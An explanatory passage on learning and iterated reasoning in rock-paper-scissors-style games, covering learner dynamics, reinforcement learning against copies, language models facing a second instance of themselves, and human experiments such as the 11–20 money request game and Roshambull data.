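Another kind of learner changes the probability of each move a little at a time, in proportion to how much better or worse that move scores than the learner's average. This is close to Skyrms's Darwin rule, but the adjustment happens over many rounds of play instead of within one deliberation.

Suppose two copies start with the same mix. Let *w*, *l* and *t* be the scores for a win, a loss and a tie, and let *Q* = *r*² + *p*² + *s*², which is 1/3 for an even mix and larger for any other. If the adjustments are very small, the product *rps*, again a rough measure of evenness, grows in proportion to its size at the rate

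(3*Q* − 1) × ((*w* + *l*)/2 − *t*)

The first factor is positive unless the mix is even, so the direction depends on whether a tie is worth more or less than the average of a win and a loss.

| Win | Loss | Tie | What two copies with the same uneven mix do |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 0 | circle the even mix at a constant distance |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | spiral in towards the even mix |
| +1 | −10 | 0 | spiral outwards, favouring each move in turn for longer and longer |

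In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the copies therefore never learn to play each move one third of the time unless they start that way. Penalizing ties is enough to make them learn it.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied pairs of such learners in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), letting the players start from different mixes and score ties differently. If ties are worth 0 to both players, their mixes move in regular cycles that nearly repeat. If a tie gives one player some amount and takes the same amount from the other, the game is still zero-sum, but the motion can become chaotic. A tiny change in one player's initial mix then eventually leads to a completely different path from some starting points, though the motion stays regular from others. They also found non-zero-sum games in which play was chaotic for a while before settling into another pattern.

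Identical players can't be in the chaotic zero-sum case, because they get the same score for a tie, and two equal scores add up to zero only if both are 0. If they also start from the same mix of moves, their mixes always match. A mix of three moves has only two numbers that can vary independently, which is too few for chaos when the mix changes continuously.

### Learning against an opponent that knows the policy

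The learners described so far discover the opponent's behaviour from its moves. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues consider learners whose rewards depend directly on their own policy, the probabilities with which they choose each action. One example is a player facing a copy that runs the same program and learns everything the player learns, so that both always use the same probabilities.

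The learner isn't given this information. It estimates each move's value and updates the estimates from the scores it receives. Bell and co-authors focus on two common ways of choosing a move from these estimates.

- An ε-greedy learner makes the move with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise tries one of the other moves. The exploration rate ε shrinks over time.
- A softmax learner gives each move a probability proportional to e^(*V*/*T*), where *V* is the move's estimated value. The number *T*, called the temperature, also falls over time. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost evenly, and at a low one it nearly always picks the move with the highest estimate.

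Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy settles, it must settle on one that passes the philosophers' test of ratifiability, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly chooses the moves that look best. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a ratifiable policy is one that is in equilibrium with itself. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner can therefore settle only on playing each move with probability one third, even though it has no concept of a copy.

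Learners that play opponents like themselves don't always settle on a fixed strategy. An ε-greedy learner can't, because it always favours one move and so never mixes evenly, apart from an initial period if ε is large. A softmax learner mixes evenly when its estimates of the moves' values are equal. Bell and colleagues report that some learners of this general type learn to mix evenly in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, but don't say which. Their argument rules out ε-greedy learners, so softmax is the obvious candidate.

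In one version of Death in Damascus, fleeing to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0 if Death predicts it, so the only ratifiable policy is to flee with probability 2/3. Softmax learners played this version for 5,000 rounds per run, with at least 20,000 runs for each of many speeds at which the temperature fell. They reliably found the ratifiable policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

The results changed noticeably at the speed where the temperature after *n* rounds is proportional to 1/√*n*, probably because random errors in an average of *n* scores shrink at about the same rate. If the temperature falls faster, small errors in the estimates strongly affect the learner's choices, and the learner acts as though one option were clearly better.

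Even slow cooling doesn't seem to work in what Bell and colleagues call Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a loss scores −10. The even mix is still the only ratifiable policy, but in their experiments softmax learners kept moving around it. With ε fixed at 0.01, ε-greedy learners favoured one move after another for longer and longer periods. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind of learner ever settles, but have not proved it. The outward spiral in the table above somewhat supports their conjecture, although it describes a simpler learner.

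Fictitious play also fails under these payoffs. If two copies start with rock, they next play paper until it has appeared 12 times, scissors until it has appeared 123 times, rock until its total is 1,234 and paper until its total is 12,345. Each total is about ten times the one before, so by the end of each run the latest move accounts for about 90 per cent of all rounds. The overall frequencies therefore never approach equilibrium, although they do in the ordinary game.

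### Language models facing a second instance

A language model can play against an actual copy of itself, because anyone can run the same model twice with the same prompt. Whether the two instances behave identically depends largely on how they pick their words. A model normally does this using softmax with an adjustable temperature. For example, a model that answers with a single word might, at temperature 1, give rock a probability of 0.6, paper 0.3 and scissors 0.1.

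| Temperature | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Chance that two instances match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 46% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 37% |

Two instances that choose each move with equal probability would match a third of the time. Raising the temperature brings this model's match rate closer to a third, but only because it weakens the model's preference for rock. If a model reasons at length before answering, two instances can also diverge early in their reasoning and choose different moves for different reasons.

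*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* includes examples of the model Kimi K2.6 reasoning about its twin. In one prompt, the model runs one of two market stalls, and another instance of it, reading the same instructions, runs the other. Each chooses whether to hold its price or slash it. Before training, the model first noted that slashing earns more whatever the other stall does. It then expected its twin to reach the same conclusion, wondered whether the twin might still choose differently, and changed direction several more times. It finally decided that it was in effect choosing for both stalls, and held its price.

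The model briefly considered that the instances might use different random numbers, which could make slashing safer, but set this aside because the prompt stressed that they were identical. It treated a same-program copy as an exact copy. This did no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where holding is the better shared policy for both kinds of copy. It would matter in rock-paper-scissors with a penalty for ties, because a model that believed a tie was certain would see no reason to mix its moves.

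The researchers then trained the model on 32 such prompts, with 16 attempts at each prompt in every training step. They graded each attempt by its average score against the other 15 and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, each cooperator averages −1/15 and each defector 16/15, so training favours defecting, even though all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated. The grading changes one attempt's choice at a time and holds the others fixed, as a causal reasoner does.

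After about 70 training steps, the model had also changed what it said about decision theory in general. It was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. It agreed that cooperating with one's twin is irrational in none of 20 tries before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. The researchers chose a simplified setting so that the effect would take few resources to produce, and they caution that they can't say how large it would be in ordinary training. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol start from a different position. When asked which theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100.

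If the game were rock-paper-scissors, the same grading method would take a model round the original loop, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Suppose eight of 16 attempts play rock, five play paper and three play scissors. Against the other 15, rock averages −2/15, paper +5/15 and scissors −3/15, so training makes paper more common. Once paper is common enough, scissors scores best, and once scissors is common enough, rock does. None of these changes raises the group's average score, which is always 0.

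## Experiments with people: how far players reason before they stop

Experiments with people can show where players stop second-guessing each other, and whether they then choose at random or fall back on habit. They can't test the original puzzle directly, because no person has an exact copy.

### Models in which everyone else stops sooner

Economists often describe limited second-guessing with a level-k model. A level-0 player follows a simple rule without thinking about the opponent, and a player at any higher level k acts as though the opponent is at level k − 1.

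In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong introduced the cognitive hierarchy model, a variant of the level-k model in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution, which is set by the average level. At an average of 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. Suppose level 0 shows rock and level 1 shows paper. A level-2 player then expects rock with probability 0.4 and paper with probability 0.6. The player shows paper, which is worth +0.4 on average, because scissors is worth only +0.2. In the level-k model, the same player would show scissors. The two models agree about level 2 only if the average level is above 2.

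In both models, every player above level 0 believes that everyone else stops reasoning at a lower level. This belief ends the regress, but nobody could hold it about an exact copy of themselves.

### A game that reveals the level

A single move in rock-paper-scissors is weak evidence of a player's level, because levels 1, 4 and 7 all lead to the same move. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game without this problem. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The obvious starting point is 20, the largest sum. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. The best response to 11 is 20.

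The players were economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. Each played once, for real money. In the basic version, 108 students played by the rules above. In a "cycle" version, 72 students could also win the bonus by asking for 20 when the other player asked for 11, which made 20 more attractive. In a "costless" version, 53 students received 20 shekels for choosing 20 and 17 for choosing any other number, so players who reasoned more than one step gave up no more money than those who stopped after one.

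| Number chosen | Level | Equilibrium, basic and cycle | Basic | Cycle | Costless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 13% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 22% | 21% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 10% | 9% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| 11 to 15 | 5 to 9 | 25% | 14% | 3% | 12% |

The students then explained their choices in writing. In the basic version, nearly all who chose 18 or 19, and 77 per cent of those who chose 17, described second-guessing. Those who chose lower numbers often said they had guessed, and only one student described 16 as the result of four steps. Six students noticed that the reasoning eventually returns to 20.

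The cognitive hierarchy model fits the basic results best when the average level is 2.36. Arad and Rubinstein found no sign of that kind of reasoning in the students' explanations, though they say the students may have used it without mentioning it.

The explanations matter because a low number can have causes other than deep reasoning. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found that depth stayed limited when people played repeatedly. Time pressure brought choices closer to equilibrium, which would look like deeper reasoning. Lindner and Sutter think hurried players relied on intuition and felt less drawn to the high numbers.

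### Rock-paper-scissors with 24 moves

*Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013) reports an experiment on second-guessing over many rounds, using a version of rock-paper-scissors with 24 numbers arranged in a circle. A player scores a point for each other player whose number is exactly one lower, and 1 counts as one above 24. At equilibrium, everyone is equally likely to choose any of the 24 numbers. In the experiment, 123 psychology students in 22 groups of two to ten played 200 rounds, with six seconds for each choice, and saw everyone's choices after every round.

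The players clustered around the same numbers and moved round the circle together, on average 4.7 places per round, rather than settling at the equilibrium. They also scored more than random players would have, which is possible because this game isn't zero-sum. Groups that were rewarded for choosing one number lower instead of one higher moved round the circle the other way. Over the 200 rounds, the average move grew by about 1.7 places.

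Frey and Goldstone count two places as one step of thinking, so they read the average hop as 2.35 steps, close to what other experiments find. If each place counts as one level instead, as it does when an agent replies to its copy's last move, the same hop is nearly five levels. The 2.35 estimate also assumes that someone who doesn't think ahead repeats their last number. Frey and Goldstone doubt that players worked through every step in six seconds, since players could get the same result by watching how far the group usually moved and hopping a little further.

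### Habits in the ordinary game

In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six to play with the usual three moves. Each group played 300 rounds, with new random pairs every round. A loss scored 0, a tie scored 1, and a win scored 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group.

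Overall, the players chose rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 33 and scissors 32, close to the even mix, but their moves depended on the previous round. Winners tended to repeat their move. When a win scored at least 2, losers were most likely to switch to the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one, such as from rock to scissors after losing to paper.

These habits produced a slow cycle in the groups. When rock was slightly more common than usual, players showing scissors lost more often and tended to switch to paper, while players showing paper won more often and stayed with it. Paper therefore became more common, then scissors, then rock again. A full cycle took about 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the score for a win. Wang and colleagues put the measured habits into a simple model, which predicted average cycling speeds close to those observed. The 2019 review *The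 Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* cautions that the model only describes behaviour, and that the habits may come from some simpler kind of learning.

One group of six players behaved almost like copies of one another. The preprint of *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) reports that after 72 rounds all six showed rock every time. In this group a win scored only 1.1 and a tie scored 1, so each player could gain just 0.1 by switching to paper. An even mix of the three moves would have averaged only 0.7 a round. The main analysis excludes this group.

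The habits vary between experiments. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors*, Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues (2016) had people play a computer that mixed the three moves evenly, and also found more switching after losses and ties than after wins. But in *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal*, a brain-imaging experiment with 46 people, players repeated a winning move only 26 per cent of the time, less than the third expected by chance. The experimenters had fixed the numbers of wins, losses and ties in advance, so no habit could have improved the players' results.

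A roughly even mix doesn't show that people have worked out the equilibrium either. *Rock-paper-scissors play* (Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez, 2021) reports an experiment in which pairs played 100 rounds with payoffs that made the equilibrium an uneven mix. Players' choices were closer to an even mix than to the equilibrium, and their sequences of moves showed various cyclic habits.

### Why moves can't reveal the reasoning

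The review *Behavioural Isomorphism, Cognitive Economy and Recursive Thought in Non-Transitive Game Strategy* (Dyson, 2019) shows that repeating a winning move out of habit and reasoning about what the opponent will do can produce identical moves. Suppose a player stays after a win and, after a loss or a tie, switches to the move that would have won. The player then always shows whatever beats the opponent's last move, so an observer can't tell whether the player is following results or replying to the opponent.

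Recursive reasoning doesn't make it easier for an observer to tell how a player chose a move. If the opponent last showed rock, the player plans paper, expects the opponent to foresee this and show scissors, and so shows rock, the opponent's last move. A player who reasons through all three steps therefore makes the same move as one who copies the opponent without thinking.

### Millions of matches on Facebook

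A richer record of past play makes these explanations easier to separate. *Behavior in Strategic Settings* (2019) uses 2.6 million matches from Roshambull, a Facebook game in which players could see their opponent's earlier moves before a match. It defines level 0 as ignoring this record, level 1 as playing the best response to the opponent's past first moves, and level 2 as playing the best response to a level-1 opponent. Level 0 therefore includes equilibrium play as well as thoughtless play.

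Among players with at least 100 matches, the average player used level 0 for 73.8 per cent of first moves, level 1 for 18.5 per cent and level 2 for 7.7 per cent. Most players mixed the levels, mainly 0 and 1. About 47 per cent of players clearly responded to the opponent's record, but only 12 per cent gave clear evidence of ever using level 2.

Many players who used their opponent's record used it crudely. Half the players were best fitted by a model in which they play whatever beats the opponent's most common move and ignore the risk of losing. If an opponent has played rock 40 per cent of the time, scissors 38 and paper 22, such a player chooses paper. Paper beats rock but loses to scissors nearly as often, so its expected score is only +0.02, while rock's is +0.16.

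Always playing at level 2 would have won 42.7 per cent of throws and lost 27.7 per cent, an average gain of about 0.15 a throw, compared with about 0.02 for level 1. But players needed to know their own past moves to play at level 2, and Roshambull showed them only their opponent's.

### Failing to escape one's own patterns

In *Adaptive Reasoning in Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Brockbank and Vul had 116 people play 300 rounds in 58 fixed pairs. The players exploited some regularities in each other's moves but left many others unexploited.

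With computer opponents, researchers can control which patterns there are to find. *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024) describes experiments in which people played against programs that followed stable patterns. *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, which models these results, reports that people easily exploited simple patterns, such as always playing rock after paper, but struggled with patterns that depended on more of the earlier moves.

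People were also poor at hiding their patterns. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul had each participant play 300 rounds against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different regularity in the participant's moves. Choosing evenly at random would have left no pattern to exploit. Halpern and Pass's penalty for randomizing looks realistic here, since people kept trying to outwit their opponents when randomizing would have served them better.

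### Ties that come from seeing the other hand

People sometimes match each other more often than chance predicts because one player can see the other, not because they think alike. In a 2012 experiment that Dyson cites, Richard Cook and colleagues had people play in person with one or both players blindfolded. Ties made up about a third of rounds, as chance predicts, when both players were blindfolded, and more than a third when one could see.

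If shared reasoning had caused the extra ties, they should have appeared in both conditions, because a blindfold doesn't make two people think less alike. The conditions differed in whether one player could see the other's hand. The likely cause is automatic imitation, which Ito (2023), in *The effect of automatic imitation in serial movements with different effectors*, describes as copying other people's gestures, often without awareness. Imitation is also a poor strategy here, since a player who sees rock coming can win by showing paper.

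A shared preference for rock can't explain the extra ties either. Two strangers who both chose rock as often as Wang and colleagues' students did would tie about 33.4 per cent of the time, barely more than players who chose each move equally often. Habits make people predictable over many rounds, but they don't make them anything like copies of each other in a single round.

### Why people stop

Arad and Rubinstein's students may have stopped after three steps because they couldn't reason further, because another step wasn't worth the trouble, or because they expected others to stop by then.

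Limited capacity has some support from psychology. Arad and Rubinstein cite a 1998 study by Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall in which most people couldn't follow a sentence of the form "A thinks that B thinks that A thinks that B thinks that A is doing something". But a player only needs to remember the last answer and subtract one, which doesn't require keeping such a sentence in mind.

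A fixed limit also cannot explain why depth changed between versions of the game. Arad and Rubinstein randomly assigned students in the same classes to the basic or cycle version, so the two groups should have had similar abilities. But 32 per cent chose the level-3 number in the basic version, compared with 10 per cent in the cycle version. They suggest that students in the cycle version expected more people to ask for 20, so more of them asked for 19.

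The payoffs fit this explanation in the basic version. Given what the other students chose, asking for 17 was worth 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels on average, more than any other request, while going a fourth step, to 16, was worth 22.4. Stopping at three steps was therefore the best choice, not a failure to think far enough. In the cycle version, however, the most popular request, 19, was worth 21.6, while 18 was worth 27.4, so many students underestimated the others by one step.

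Economists also model the depth of reasoning as a choice, in which people take another step only if they expect it to be worth the effort. In the costless version, students no longer gave up more money with each step, yet they still rarely went beyond three. Each step still took some mental effort, but very little, because it only meant subtracting one more shekel. Effort is a better explanation for Roshambull, where players would have had to remember their own moves over many matches to use level 2.

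In a single game, then, players seem to stop reasoning mostly because of their beliefs about other people, though real limits on memory and attention may make those beliefs reasonable.

Wolff (2021) studied how people choose when they no longer expect more reasoning to help. His experiments used several games, including hide-and-seek, in which the options had labels such as "A", "B", "A" and "A". People chose much as they did when betting on one of the same options in a lottery. They tended to pick options without distinguishing features and options that were easy to reach, such as those near the middle. Wolff found no evidence that they exploited this tendency in others.
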